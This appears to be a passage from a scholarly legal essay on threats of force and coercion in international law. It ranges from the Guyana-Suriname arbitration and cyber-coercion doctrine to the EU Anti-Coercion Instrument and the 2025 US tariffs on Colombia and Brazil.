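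The arbitrators accepted that a state may use force to enforce its laws at sea if the force is unavoidable, reasonable and necessary. But they held, mainly on the testimony of Netterville and Barber, that Suriname's action "seemed more akin to a threat of military action". Suriname had used naval boats in waters that another state claimed, and Jones had spoken of unspecified consequences instead of arrest or prosecution. Those facts might justify the result, but the tribunal did not say which of them mattered, or how to distinguish law enforcement from a threat of force. A coastguard officer can therefore learn very little from the award about how to stay within the law, except perhaps to name the offence and the penalty.

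As a fallback, Suriname argued that the order was a lawful countermeasure because Guyana had first broken international law by authorising drilling in disputed waters. The arbitrators rejected this without deciding whether Guyana had done wrong, because countermeasures may not involve the threat or use of force. They added that Suriname had a peaceful alternative under the convention, which provides for compulsory dispute settlement and allows a state to ask for urgent interim measures.

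Suriname also tried to block the claim by arguing that Guyana had "unclean hands". The arbitrators doubted that international law contains such a doctrine. They said that any such doctrine would cover only a continuing breach of the same obligation, whereas Guyana had authorised no more drilling after the incident and had not threatened anyone.

The arbitrators found Suriname's threat unlawful but awarded Guyana no money, because it had not proved its losses. They also declined to order Suriname to make no further threats. Their boundary gave Guyana the place where the rig had been, and they considered this a sufficient remedy. Suriname therefore faced little consequence beyond the finding itself, although its threat had stopped the drilling.

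### How often states object

Roscini argues that states condemn threats more often than is commonly believed, citing treaties, Security Council debates, resolutions and court pleadings. The Council condemned Southern Rhodesia's threats against Zambia in 1973, demanded in 1985 that Israel stop threatening Tunisia, and condemned South Africa's threats against its neighbours in 1986. Many governments criticised the threats against Iraq before the 2003 invasion. He concludes that the ban on threats is customary law as well as treaty law.

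This is good evidence that states regard the ban as law, but it does not show how often they object, because Roscini did not start from a list of threats and check the response to each. None of the Council condemnations he cites was aimed at a permanent member, as expected given that permanent members can veto resolutions. He also acknowledges that in many cases states stayed silent. When the United States threatened force during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, only the Soviet delegate in the Council called it a breach of the Charter.

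Kleczkowska (2023), in *Threats of Force and International Law*, uses a stricter method, counting a statement or deployment as a possible threat only if a state or international organisation called it one. She finds that states often report threats to the Council, but that international bodies usually only acknowledge the complaint, and that condemnation is a "rarity". Unlike Roscini, she regards the ban as treaty law only, although the International Court of Justice found in 1986 that it was also customary law.

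The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Roscini relies largely on protests by individual governments, while Kleczkowska describes the response of international bodies. Her method also leaves out threats that nobody reported, so the true rate of condemnation is probably lower still. She decided to write the book because of the 2017 exchange of nuclear threats between the United States and North Korea, in which neither government accused the other of breaching Article 2(4).

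Sturchler studied the question through crises, including the 1988 clash between China and Vietnam over the Spratly Islands and the war over Nagorno-Karabakh in 1991 and 1992. He also examined why other states reacted or stayed silent. A government's silence is evidence against the ban only if the government thought the threat was lawful. Governments may also stay silent because they are relieved that no war followed, or because a war did follow and the earlier threat no longer seemed important.

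### How often threats work

Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) lists 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened military force if it refused. In a 2013 article, Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful if the target met all the demands and the threatening state did not have to fight on a large scale. By that standard, threats succeeded about 20% of the time when they came from nuclear-armed states, about 32% when they came from other states, and about 30% overall.

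The figures count against Sadurska's argument, because threats that usually fail are a poor substitute for war. But they do not show that most threats lead to war, since a threatener can also give up or settle for less. The collection leaves out deterrent threats like B's, which are the easiest to defend legally and may well work more often. Like the sanctions data, it also omits private demands and concessions that states made before anyone threatened them.

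Sechser has offered an explanation for failed threats by powerful states in particular. A weak target may be able to accept the first demand but fear that giving in will invite another, and a very strong state has trouble convincing anyone that it will stop. If A takes one of B's islands by threatening to invade, B has reason to wonder whether A will demand the rest of its coast.

### The elements of an unlawful threat

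These cases and surveys suggest that an unlawful threat has four elements: a message, credibility, a demand, and a threatened act that would be unlawful if carried out. Lawyers broadly agree on the first. The target has to learn of the threat, so secret manoeuvres may be preparation for an attack but cannot be a threat. The speaker must also control the harm. If a third government tells B that A is about to invade, it is warning B, not threatening it.

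The law is less settled on how explicit the message must be. Brownlie, acting for Libya in a case over the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing, argued that a government makes a threat when it says it may use force if necessary. The United States replied that it had made no decision about force, so its statements were not threats. The judges never ruled on the point. The Surinamese order was vaguer about the harm than most such statements, but it set a deadline and was backed by a gunboat.

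Kleczkowska treats credibility and the threatening state's intent as elements of a threat of force. Roscini also looks for hostile intention, because otherwise any strong army near a border might count as a threat. The Suriname award is hard to reconcile with a strict requirement of intent, since the arbitrators found a threat even though the officers denied any plan to use force. A better test would be whether a reasonable person in the target's position would have expected force, because the target cannot read the officer's orders and a bluff can frighten a crew off a rig as well as a real plan can.

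Brownlie's definition of a threat includes a demand, but Roscini and Kleczkowska both deny that the law requires one. Roscini's example is a dictator who vows to annihilate a neighbour whatever it does. Article 2(4) does not mention demands, and it would be odd if the vow were lawful because it had no conditions attached. Some scholars still hold that a threat must seek a specific response from the target. Most threats do, and a demand is often the best evidence of the purpose of a troop movement.

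The last element is the symmetry rule, which lawyers have challenged from both sides. Sadurska would allow some threats of unlawful force, while Sturchler considers whether a threat might be illegal even if the force would be lawful. Kleczkowska accepts the rule but adds that a state with a right to use force should normally threaten first, because force is a last resort. This is sensible when an invader has already occupied territory, as in 1982, when Britain threatened to remove Argentine troops from the Falkland Islands, but less so when a state's cities are being bombed.

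## Cyber operations and two accounts of coercion, 2007 to 2023

In April 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. For about three weeks afterwards, floods of junk traffic knocked out the websites of the Estonian government, banks and newspapers. Estonia blamed Russia, which denied involvement. No soldier had crossed the border, so few lawyers would have called the attacks force. They were also hard to call coercion, if coercion means threatening someone into doing something, because the attackers never offered to stop in return for anything.

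NATO opened a cyber defence centre in Tallinn the next year, and the centre invited a group of lawyers to work out how existing law applies to such operations. They published the *Tallinn Manual* in 2013 and a second edition in 2017. The manual is not legally binding, but it prompted governments to publish their own views. According to the *Australian Statement on International Law* (2026), from Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, all states now accept that existing international law covers what they do in cyberspace. This agreement does not settle which attacks the law forbids.

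Governments had managed for decades without defining coercion, because the clear cases involved soldiers or rebels and nobody could settle the argument over sanctions. Cyber operations made a definition harder to avoid, since most are too mild to count as force. A victim can always respond with retorsion, such as expelling diplomats, but it can take countermeasures only if the attacker has broken a rule of international law. The rule against intervention is the obvious candidate, but under the Nicaragua test, intervention is unlawful only if it is coercive.

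One example is the NotPetya attack of 2017, which Britain's attorney general, Suella Braverman, recalled in her May 2022 speech *International Law in Future Frontiers*. NotPetya looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, but its main purpose was to disrupt. It hit Ukraine's banks, energy companies and government offices, and cost companies around the world hundreds of millions. The ransom demand was a disguise, so a definition of coercion that requires a real demand would not cover the attack.

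### Six definitions

The Dutch government defined coercion in its position paper *International law in cyberspace* (2019), as did the German government in *On the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2021). Australia's current wording appears in the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), which collects the views of fifteen states. Braverman gave the British definition in her speech. *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law* (Milanovic, 2023) quotes the definitions from the Tallinn Manual and New Zealand.

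| Definition | Year | What coercion means | Must the acting state intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn Manual | 2017 | Forcing a state to act, or not to act, against its will | Yes, according to most of the experts |
| Netherlands | 2019 | Compelling a state to take a course it would not choose voluntarily | Yes |
| New Zealand | 2020 | Depriving a state of control over inherently sovereign functions | Yes, though effects can be evidence of intent |
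| Germany | 2021 | Significantly influencing or thwarting a state's internal processes and manifestly bending its will | Yes |
| Australia | 2021 | Depriving a state of the ability to control, decide or govern inherently sovereign matters | Either intent or effect is enough |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | Depriving a state of "freedom of control" over matters it may decide freely | Left open |

Suppose State A wipes the computers that dispatch State B's ambulances and says nothing. A has harmed B, but it is hard to name a course of action that A forced on B, so the Dutch definition doesn't fit well. Braverman said such an operation may be coercive even if nobody can identify a specific act that the victim had to perform or avoid. Her examples included disrupting ambulance dispatch, cutting power to homes, crippling tax collection and altering an election count.

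The German government's examples of intervention are broader than its definition. The definition seems to require that A bend B's will, which wiping the computers does not do. But the government also accepts that disabling electronic voting systems may be intervention, and that doesn't bend anyone's will in the ordinary sense either.

Britain had a reason to define coercion broadly. It holds that a cyber operation does not break international law merely by infringing another state's sovereignty. Jeremy Wright was the first minister to state this position, in *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century* (2018). The Dutch and German governments think such an infringement can break international law, so they could call the attack on the ambulance system unlawful without calling it coercive. Britain has to rely more on the rule against intervention, which covers only coercive acts.

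The definitions also differ on whether an accident can count as intervention. In one of Milanovic's examples, state A plants malware in state B's military command system and it spreads to B's election commission, disrupting a vote. Germany and New Zealand would not call this intervention unless A meant to interfere with B's internal affairs, but Australia might. In 2020 Australia described coercive means as those that "effectively deprive" a state of control, according to *National position of Australia (2020)* from the CCDCOE, the NATO centre in Tallinn. A year later it added "or are intended to deprive". The addition covers failed attacks, but because of the "or", an accident with serious effects still counts.

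Caroline Krass, general counsel of the US Department of Defense, warned in 2023 that a test based only on loss of control could classify almost any disruptive operation as intervention, including one whose effects nobody planned. Requiring intent avoids this problem, but it also lets any attacker claim that the effects were unintended.

### Threats that fail and threats that are bluffs

Milanovic, who was helping to edit the third Tallinn Manual, argues that lawyers have been using the word "coercion" for two kinds of conduct. The first is the extortion model. State A makes a demand about something state B is entitled to decide, and threatens to harm B if B refuses. If B refuses, A may inflict the harm and offer to stop once B gives in. The harm need not be related to the demand, so A can attack B's banks to change B's choice of allies. B can still refuse, but A has made the consequences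 of refusing worse.

Such a threat can end in four ways. B may give in at once, so A never has to act. B may refuse, suffer the harm and then give in. B may hold out while the harm continues, as Cuba has done under the American embargo. Or B may refuse and A may do nothing.

Milanovic counts all four as coercion because A has tried to dictate B's choice in each. If coercion had to succeed to be unlawful, a state would lose the law's protection by resisting. Krass similarly argued that, under such a rule, the same cyberattack would be unlawful against a country with weak defences but not against one with strong defences, which would have no right to take countermeasures. The African Union also considers an unsuccessful attempt at intervention unlawful, according to the CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*.

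This is convincing for threats that A carries out. It is slightly less convincing when B refuses and nothing happens, since B may have lost very little. But B will often have spent money preparing for A to carry out the threat, and if empty threats were lawful, A could threaten all its neighbours and see which gave in.

Bluffs count for a related reason. A must intend its threat to change B's decision, but need not intend to carry it out. B usually can't tell whether A is bluffing, so Milanovic asks only whether B reasonably believed the threat. On this view, never having meant to use force would not help the Surinamese officers who ordered a drilling rig out of disputed waters in 2000.

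### Qatar's thirteen demands

The pressure on Qatar in 2017 fits the extortion model well, although the harm, unusually, began before the demands were made. Saudi Arabia and its three allies cut their links with Qatar in early June, and three of the four states told Qatari citizens to leave. Later that month, all four gave Qatar ten days to accept their demands, in effect threatening to continue the harm. In 2018 there were also reports that Saudi Arabia might dig a canal along the border and turn Qatar into an island.

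Most of the demands concerned matters that Qatar was free to decide, such as closing Al Jazeera, shutting a Turkish military base, reducing its ties with Iran and aligning its policies with its neighbours'. Some demands may have been proper, since Qatar had a duty to stop supporting terrorist organisations if it was doing so, as the four states alleged and Qatar denied. But proper demands do not excuse improper ones, and the four states at first insisted on the whole list.

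Qatar found new shipping routes and used its gas wealth to support its banks. In January 2021 the four states restored relations, although Al Jazeera was still broadcasting and the Turkish base was still open. In Milanovic's view, Qatar's resistance does not affect whether the pressure was coercive. The harder question is whether the harm was of the right kind, or serious enough, to count as coercive.

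### Election hacking and the control model

If A secretly alters the vote count in B so that A's preferred candidate wins, A makes no demand and threatens nobody. B's government does not weigh the consequences of refusing and may never learn what happened. Milanovic calls this the control model, in which A directly takes away B's ability to control one of its protected choices.

A's act must therefore affect the protected choice itself, whereas an extortionist can attack anything the target values. B does not need to know about the act. If B discovered the false count, it could annul the result and hold the vote again, so a rule that required knowledge would not cover the most successful attacks. Milanovic would also include attempts that B's security services stop in time, just as paying officers to stage a coup is intervention even if the coup fails.

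The control model also explains some older rules. Paying another country's rebels is intervention even if the payer demands nothing from that country's government. Many lawyers also consider it intervention to recognise a breakaway region as a state too early, which denies the existing government's authority over its own territory.

One could object that this isn't coercion. A pickpocket takes away your control of your money, but we call that theft, and call only what a mugger does coercion. Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany have argued that election hacking breaks the rule against intervention although it is not coercive. Milanovic replies that they don't define coercion, and that police officers coerce a suspect when they arrest him or seize his money, whether or not they demand anything. That is fair, though a suspect usually knows he is being arrested, while a state may not know its election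 has been hacked. The label matters because the governments that have published positions treat coercion as essential to intervention. If altering a vote count were not coercion, it would fall outside the rule, which hardly anyone wants.

Altering the vote count is clearly coercive. The German government thinks that spreading disinformation could also be coercive if it deliberately incites riots that keep people from voting, because the effect would resemble support for insurgents. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole and released emails from the American Democratic Party. The leak may have influenced the election, but it is hard to say that it took away the voters' choice, because they could still make up their own minds and officials counted their votes.

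The control model could also apply widely to trade. The United States restricts exports of advanced microchips to China to hold back China's chip production. China is presumably entitled to develop that industry, and the controls have had a substantial effect on it. Milanovic leaves open whether the effect is severe enough to be coercion. If it is, the rule would be broader in one respect than the ban developing countries sought in the 1960s, which covered economic measures only when a state used them to extract something.

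### How much harm is enough

Both models need a threshold, because governments put pressure on one another all the time. Milanovic discusses three possible thresholds for the extortion model.

The narrowest threshold covers force, support for rebels and any other method that states have specifically agreed to call coercive. It is the most certain of the three and the closest to what governments do, since they have never agreed to include sanctions. Its main defect is that states must agree on each new method before it counts as coercive. In 2023, for example, most states had not published a view on election hacking. Under this threshold, the rule against intervention also adds little to Article 2(4), which already prohibits most of the methods covered. A's threat to stop buying B's oil unless B cedes an island would not be coercion under it, however badly B needed the money.

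Another approach is to include any harm that would violate the rights of the target state or its citizens. This covers destructive malware in hospitals, sanctions that break a trade treaty, and hostage diplomacy, such as China's detention of two Canadians in 2018 after Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese company Huawei. The main advantage is that threats become unlawful too. No rule clearly forbids a government from threatening to break a trade agreement, but under this approach the threat would be intervention if the government used it to dictate a protected choice.

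The rights approach misses harm that breaks no other rule, such as ending aid to a country that cannot do without it. The oil threat would count as coercion only if A had promised to keep buying. The Nicaragua case raises another difficulty, which Milanovic does not discuss. The judges held that the embargo broke a treaty but not the rule against intervention. If violating the target's rights were enough, the embargo should have broken both.

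The third threshold is the severity of the harm, whether or not it is otherwise unlawful. Milanovic favours including severe harm. The embargo on Cuba would count, and so would the oil threat if oil paid for most of B's budget. Severity depends on the target, since a measure that would ruin San Marino might barely affect the United States. Germany and Australia already refer to the scale of an operation or the damage it does, and the European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, still a draft when Milanovic wrote, used a similar idea.

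This threshold is also the vaguest. For years Greece blocked its northern neighbour's entry into NATO and the European Union because it objected to the name Macedonia. A country is clearly entitled to choose its own name, but it is unclear whether exclusion from two organisations is severe enough to meet the threshold. Milanovic would set the threshold high to protect ordinary bargaining. Even with a high threshold, the more a country came to depend on another's purchases, the less freely the buyer could use them as leverage. Some governments might therefore avoid becoming a poor country's main customer. The severity test could also miss minor but plainly unlawful pressure, such as arresting two citizens of a large country.

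### The blackmail argument

The severity test works only if an otherwise lawful act can become unlawful when a state attaches a demand to it. Blackmail law shows that this is possible. A man who learns of an acquaintance's affair may lawfully tell the acquaintance's wife, and he may lawfully ask the acquaintance for money. But in many countries he commits a crime if he asks for money in return for keeping quiet. Milanovic concludes that a threat to cut off trade could likewise be unlawful even if cutting off trade is lawful.

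The argument proves that the combination can be unlawful, not that it always is. A union leader who threatens a strike unless wages rise is bargaining, while one who demands a private payment to call off the strike may be committing extortion. Domestic law can distinguish the two. English law punishes only "unwarranted" demands, and German law requires that the threat be "reprehensible" in view of its aim. The rule against intervention has no such test. It does require that the demand concern a protected choice, which excludes some legitimate bargaining, but many ordinary trade demands also concern protected choices.

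The oil threat is also more like a boycott than blackmail. A customer who tells a shop to change its policy or lose her business commits no crime, because she is free to spend her money elsewhere. The comparison is weaker if she is the shop's only customer, which is roughly the situation the severity test is meant to cover.

English judges were reluctant to apply this reasoning to states. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court considered Ukraine's claim that Russia had forced it to take out loans governed by English law. English law can set aside a contract obtained through illegitimate pressure, sometimes even if the threatened act was lawful. The judges held that economic measures by one state against another could not count as illegitimate pressure, partly because states had used them "since classical times". They sent Ukraine's allegations about threats of force to trial. Although they were deciding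 a point of English contract law, they distinguished force from economic pressure much as states had at Vienna in 1969.

### Pressure to obey the law

The 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration forbids intervention "for any reason whatever". A government that imposes sanctions for a good cause therefore can't easily call them coercive but justified, so it tends to deny that they are coercive. Milanovic thinks this has distorted the debate. Sanctions on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine were obviously meant to bend its will, and it would be odd to deny this only because the aim was good.

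He looks for the justification in the reserved domain instead. A state is not free to break its legal duties, so pressure that only pushes it to obey them does not interfere with a protected choice and is not intervention. Russia had no right to invade Ukraine, so sanctions aimed only at ending the invasion fall outside the rule against intervention. They could still break a trade treaty or harm human rights, and would then need a separate defence.

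The exception does not apply where the target has discretion. If a treaty requires B to reduce pollution in a shared river but lets it choose the method, A may press for cleaner water but not for the closure of a particular factory.

One objection is that A will judge its own case. It will almost always claim that the island is its own, that B is occupying it illegally, and that A is using the oil boycott only to make B obey the law. Nearly every government with a territorial claim could say the same.

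Milanovic replies that whether A has the rights it claims is an objective question, and that if A is wrong, its boycott is intervention. States that take countermeasures run the same risk. The comparison supports his argument less than it first appears to, because countermeasures are also subject to other limits, such as proportionality, which would not apply to A's boycott unless it broke some other rule. Milanovic accepts that pressure far out of proportion to the breach would still not be intervention, and leaves other rules to deal with the harm.

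A safer exception would cover only duties that the target admits or that an independent body has confirmed. Sanctions on Russia would fit this narrower exception reasonably well. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, and 141 states voted in the General Assembly to deplore its aggression. Some uncomfortable cases would remain. For example, Iran detained two British-Iranians to make Britain pay a debt of £400 million that Britain did not dispute. On Milanovic's account this was not intervention, although it violated the detainees' human rights.

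None of this makes a threat of force lawful. A may not threaten to invade the island even if it has the better legal claim.

### The threat that Russia denied

In December 2021 Russia published demands that NATO rule out Ukrainian membership. *The threat of Russia's force in Ukraine* (Jankovic and Roeben, 2024) collects estimates that Russia's build-up around Ukraine numbered between 100,000 and 190,000 soldiers. Russian officials repeatedly denied any plan to invade. At the Security Council on 31 January 2022, Russia's representative argued that moving troops within its own territory was a domestic matter, and China agreed.

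That defence was poor on its own terms, because some of the troops were in Belarus and others in Crimea, which Russia had seized from Ukraine in 2014. It also misses the point, because although a state may generally station troops where it likes inside its borders, it can still use them to threaten another state.

Jankovic and Roeben judge whether Russia was threatening force with a test from an international inquiry into the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia. The inquiry inferred hostile intent from a deployment that was unusual, suspiciously timed, growing, close to the target, staged like a real clash and easy to connect with a foreign policy message. Russia's build-up near Ukraine fits this description closely. NATO reported that the troops had medical units and logistics, and Ukraine said that landing ships and minesweepers were exercising in the Black Sea.

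Ukraine's reaction complicates the case. Its military intelligence chief predicted an attack by late January, but President Volodymyr Zelensky urged the world not to panic. In mid-February he asked anyone with information that Russia would certainly invade on the 16th to share it. The United States warned repeatedly that Russia might attack, while Turkey's president called an invasion unrealistic. Jankovic and Roeben suggest that other states' warnings can help establish a threat when the target doubts or ignores it, though they add that such statements usually serve political interests.

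A test of reasonable expectation works better here, as it did in the Suriname case. A state should not lose a legal claim because its president stayed calm, whatever his reason. Zelensky may have doubted the warnings, or he may have hidden his fear to protect the economy.

An outsider could recognise Russia's threat to Ukraine before the war. In *Russia's Threat to Ukraine a Violation of International Law*, dated 4 February 2022, Peters (2022) inferred from the timing, location and exceptional nature of the manoeuvres that Russia was declaring its readiness to use force. She then applied the symmetry rule, reasoning that a neighbour's membership of a defensive alliance is not an armed attack, so Russia had no right to use force against Ukraine and therefore no right to threaten force.

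Peters found the rule much less useful for Western deployments in the region. Nobody knew what those forces would do if Russia invaded, so there was no definite act to test for legality. She instead asked which side was escalating, and concluded that the Western deployments were not an unlawful threat because they were a reaction to Russia's.

Milanovic treats the build-up as a veiled threat and says that such threats are usually easy to prove, since a threat has to reach its target to work. This case was more complicated because Russia addressed many of its demands to the United States and NATO, while the harm would fall on Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin may also have decided to invade whatever the answer was. If so, the demands were a pretext, and the extortion model fits badly because compliance would not have prevented the harm. Lawyers such as Roscini and Kleczkowska, who do not require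 a demand, would still consider the build-up an unlawful threat.

Peters noted that no international court could hear a case against Russia for breaching the Charter. Russia invaded on 24 February, and the next day it vetoed a Security Council resolution deploring the attack.

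## Anti-coercion laws, tariff threats and open threats of force, 2023 to 2026

In late 2021, while Russian troops gathered around Ukraine, China put diplomatic and economic pressure on Lithuania. In November, Lithuania had let Taiwan open a "Taiwanese Representative Office" in Vilnius. Most such offices in Europe are named after Taipei, because China regards Taiwan as one of its provinces and objects to any name that suggests a separate state. China downgraded its diplomatic relations with Lithuania, and within weeks Lithuanian goods stopped clearing Chinese customs.

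According to the European Commission's *WT/DS610*, a summary of the trade case that followed, China also restricted imports from multinational companies that used Lithuanian parts, and cut its own exports to Lithuania. From February 2022 it banned Lithuanian alcohol, beef, dairy products, logs and peat, citing health rules. Lithuania's exports to China in the first ten months of 2022 were 80% lower than a year before.

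China never announced an embargo and denied ordering companies to stop trading, though it told Lithuania to correct its mistake. Anyone trying to prove coercion therefore had to infer from the timing that the demand and the lost trade were linked. China bought only about 1% of Lithuania's exports, so the direct loss would probably fall below the severity threshold that Milanovic favours. The pressure on multinationals was potentially more harmful, because it gave German manufacturers a reason to drop their Lithuanian suppliers.

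The demand itself was also disputed. When the two countries established relations in 1991, Lithuania recognised Beijing as China's only government and promised not to have official relations with Taiwan. If the office's name broke that promise, Lithuania was not free to choose it. Lithuania answered that the office is not a diplomatic mission, so the promise did not apply.

In January 2022 the European Union took the dispute over China's pressure on Lithuania to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which can rule only on trade agreements. Lithuania's foreign minister, Gabrielius Landsbergis, called the pressure illegal, but his ministry's statement based this on trade law. The United States joined as a third party, and the U.S. Trade Representative's *U.S. Third-Party Submission* (2023) repeats the U.S. call on China to lift "these coercive economic measures".

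The EU suspended the case twice and dropped it on 1 December 2025, before any panel had ruled. It told the WTO that "relevant trade has resumed", as Third World Network reported. Lithuania did not object, but its foreign ministry said China was still restricting five categories of exports and sanctioning two Lithuanian banks, according to Via Baltica's *Lithuania*.

China may still get what it wanted from Lithuania. *Lithuania wants to normalise ties with China. Does that mean divorcing Taiwan?* (Valiūnas, 2026) reported in July that Lithuania's incoming government hoped to restore relations with China as quickly as possible. On 24 September, Lithuanian diplomats gave the head of the Taiwanese office an informal document asking for the office to change its name by 1 October (Daily Baltic, *Lithuanian ministry urges Taiwan to rename Vilnius office*, 2026). In return they offered an investment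 agreement and talks on double taxation. Taiwan refused (Daily Baltic, *Taiwanese office in Vilnius says it will not change its name*, 2026), and Lithuania's foreign minister denied having put any pressure on the office. On 1 December, a presidential adviser called the change "a very small matter" and said that Lithuania did not want to close the office (Daily Baltic, *Lithuania says Taiwan office can stay under a new name*, 2026).

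A 2023 count of sanctions would have listed this episode as a failure. If the name changes, it will be hard to say how much the pressure contributed, because voters had also replaced the government and Taiwanese investment in Lithuania had stayed modest.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU was already planning a defence against such pressure. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument* traces the idea to Donald Trump's first term, when the United States put tariffs on European steel and aluminium and threatened sanctions over a Russian gas pipeline. It treats Lithuania's case as the immediate catalyst. The instrument has been in force since 27 December 2023.

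Under Article 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), a country outside the EU engages in economic coercion when it "applies or threatens to apply" a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act, and so interferes in "legitimate sovereign choices". The act can be a law or merely a stated position. Because the definition includes threats, it covers cases that the UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on unilateral measures left out.

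The EU must take five factors into account:

- how severe, broad and lasting the measure is, and how much pressure it creates
- whether the country has a pattern of interfering in this way
- how far the measure encroaches on an area of sovereignty
- whether the country is acting on a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised
- whether it made serious attempts to settle the matter before acting

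The factor on legitimate concerns serves roughly the same purpose as the word "unwarranted" in English blackmail law. The preamble's examples are peace and security, human rights, the environment and climate change, which are also the usual reasons for the EU's own sanctions. A government under those sanctions could fairly call this list self-serving, but any rule that covers lawful trade measures needs some way to separate good demands from bad ones, and the EU has at least put its criterion in writing.

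| Step | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Examining the measure | European Commission | Normally up to 4 months |
| Finding that it is coercion | Council of member governments, by qualified majority | 8 weeks, normally no more than 10 |
| Consulting the other country and assessing whether to respond | Commission, which needs the backing of a committee of member states to respond | Normally up to 6 months |
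| Putting the response into effect | Commission | Normally up to 3 months |

If every step took the full time allowed, a response would start about fifteen months after the examination began. The Commission can choose from tariffs, quotas, exclusion from public contracts, and limits on services, investment, banking and intellectual property rights. The response may not exceed the injury to the EU. If the coercion is only a threat, the response takes effect on the day the other country carries it out.

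The regulation also lets the EU find that coercion exists without claiming that it breaks international law, but the EU's response must then comply with its own treaty obligations. It may break those obligations only if the coercion was itself a wrongful act, as the rules on countermeasures require. Under the preamble, for coercion to be wrongful, the other country must be demanding something that the target is not obliged to do and that falls within the target's sovereignty, and the coercion must reach a threshold that depends "both on the objectives pursued and the means used". Coercion in support of a very improper demand might therefore reach the threshold with less harm.

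By early December 2026, the EU had never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, published in November 2026 by the trade research group GTPO, attributes this to the required Council vote. GTPO counted 27 public episodes of economic coercion against member states since 2016. The broadest involved seven states, but a qualified majority needs at least fifteen, and twelve states do not appear in the data. Governments that are not under pressure therefore have to risk retaliation to help those that are. GTPO proposes letting the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred, while governments control the response.

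The figures show that a target needs other members' help, but not that they would always refuse it. The proposal would also have a drawback, because a finding by the Commission would be weaker evidence of what states accept as law than one that fifteen governments had voted for. Zurstrassen and Schaupp likewise argue in *Europe needs new trade tools* (2026) that the obstacle is political. Wolf adds in *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance* (2026) that the EU still lacks clear guidelines on when to apply countermeasures.

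On 9 December the Commission is due to propose a faster tool, an emergency brake that would let it restrict access to the EU market before finishing an investigation, according to B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026). The brake is aimed mainly at unfair competition, so it would not replace the anti-coercion instrument.

### Colombia and Brazil

In his second term, Trump was unusually explicit in linking tariffs to political demands. On 26 January 2025, Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, turned back two American military aircraft carrying deported Colombians. Trump announced visa bans and a 25% tariff on all Colombian goods, rising to 50% after a week. Petro threatened retaliatory tariffs. That night the White House announced that Colombia had agreed to take deportees without restriction, including on military aircraft, and Trump suspended the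 tariffs.

States generally have to take back their own citizens, so part of the demand was proper. But Petro had objected to the military planes and to how the deportees were treated, and a state is free to refuse landing rights to foreign military aircraft. Trump was therefore pressing Colombia to meet its obligation in a way the law did not require, and Milanovic's exception for pressure to obey the law does not cover that. The tariffs would also have broken a trade treaty between the two countries that promised Colombia mostly duty-free access.

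The demand on Brazil was harder to defend. On 9 July 2025 Trump wrote to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva that the United States would charge a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods from 1 August. Brazil's former president, Jair Bolsonaro, was on trial for plotting a coup after losing the 2022 election, and Trump wrote that the trial should end immediately. He also complained about Brazilian court orders against American social media companies and about a trade deficit, although the United States had a surplus with Brazil.

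On 30 July Trump ordered a 40% tariff on top of an existing 10%, with exemptions for aircraft, orange juice and hundreds of other products. The United States also sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, the judge in charge of the case. In September the court convicted Bolsonaro and sentenced him to more than 27 years. Trump removed the 40% tariff from coffee, beef and other foods in November and lifted the sanctions on Moraes in December, although Brazil had not met the US demand on the trial.

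There is a good case that the tariffs breached the rule of non-intervention. A country's choice to try a politician in its own courts is one of the clearest examples of the reserved domain, and Lula had no power to stop the trial. The intent to coerce is easy to prove from the letter. The harm also violated Brazil's rights, because the United States had promised other WTO members not to exceed certain tariffs or single any of them out. That is enough to meet one of the thresholds Milanovic considers. The tariffs' failure is no defence if attempted coercion counts.

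The best reply relies on the Nicaragua judgment, which did not treat even a complete embargo as unlawful intervention. It would be odd, then, to treat a tariff with hundreds of exemptions as one. The United States was buying about 12% of Brazil's exports, worth less than 2% of Brazil's national income, and the exemptions covered more than 40% of that trade. Brazil could afford to refuse, and did. On this view, Brazil has a complaint only under trade law.

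An American lawyer could also make the weaker argument that the pressure was for human rights, since the administration accused Brazil of persecuting Bolsonaro and censoring Americans. But Trump asked for Bolsonaro's trial to end rather than for fairer procedure, and no international body had found the trial unlawful.

The counterargument from the Nicaragua judgment is strong, but it rests on a single sentence that the judges did not explain and that concerned a different campaign. The argument for a breach probably succeeds if the threshold depends on the demand as well as the harm, as in the preamble to the EU's anti-coercion regulation, and probably fails if only severe harm counts. Brazil requested WTO consultations in August 2025, and the United States replied that its national security measures were not open to review there.

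Brazil had also passed its own Economic Reciprocity Law in April 2025. The law allows Brazil to respond when another country uses or threatens trade measures to interfere in its "legitimate and sovereign" choices, which is nearly the EU's wording. In 1945, Brazil's delegates had tried and failed to extend the prohibition in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter to economic measures.

### What the Supreme Court decided

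Trump imposed the tariffs on Brazil under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the act does not authorise tariffs. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the majority found no sign in the act that Congress had delegated that power to the president.

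The decision concerned only the division of power within the American government. The judges did not consider whether the tariffs broke trade treaties or amounted to intervention, and Congress could still authorise the same tariff for the same purpose. Importers gained a basis for reclaiming what they had paid, but the ruling did not entitle Brazil's government to a remedy for the pressure.

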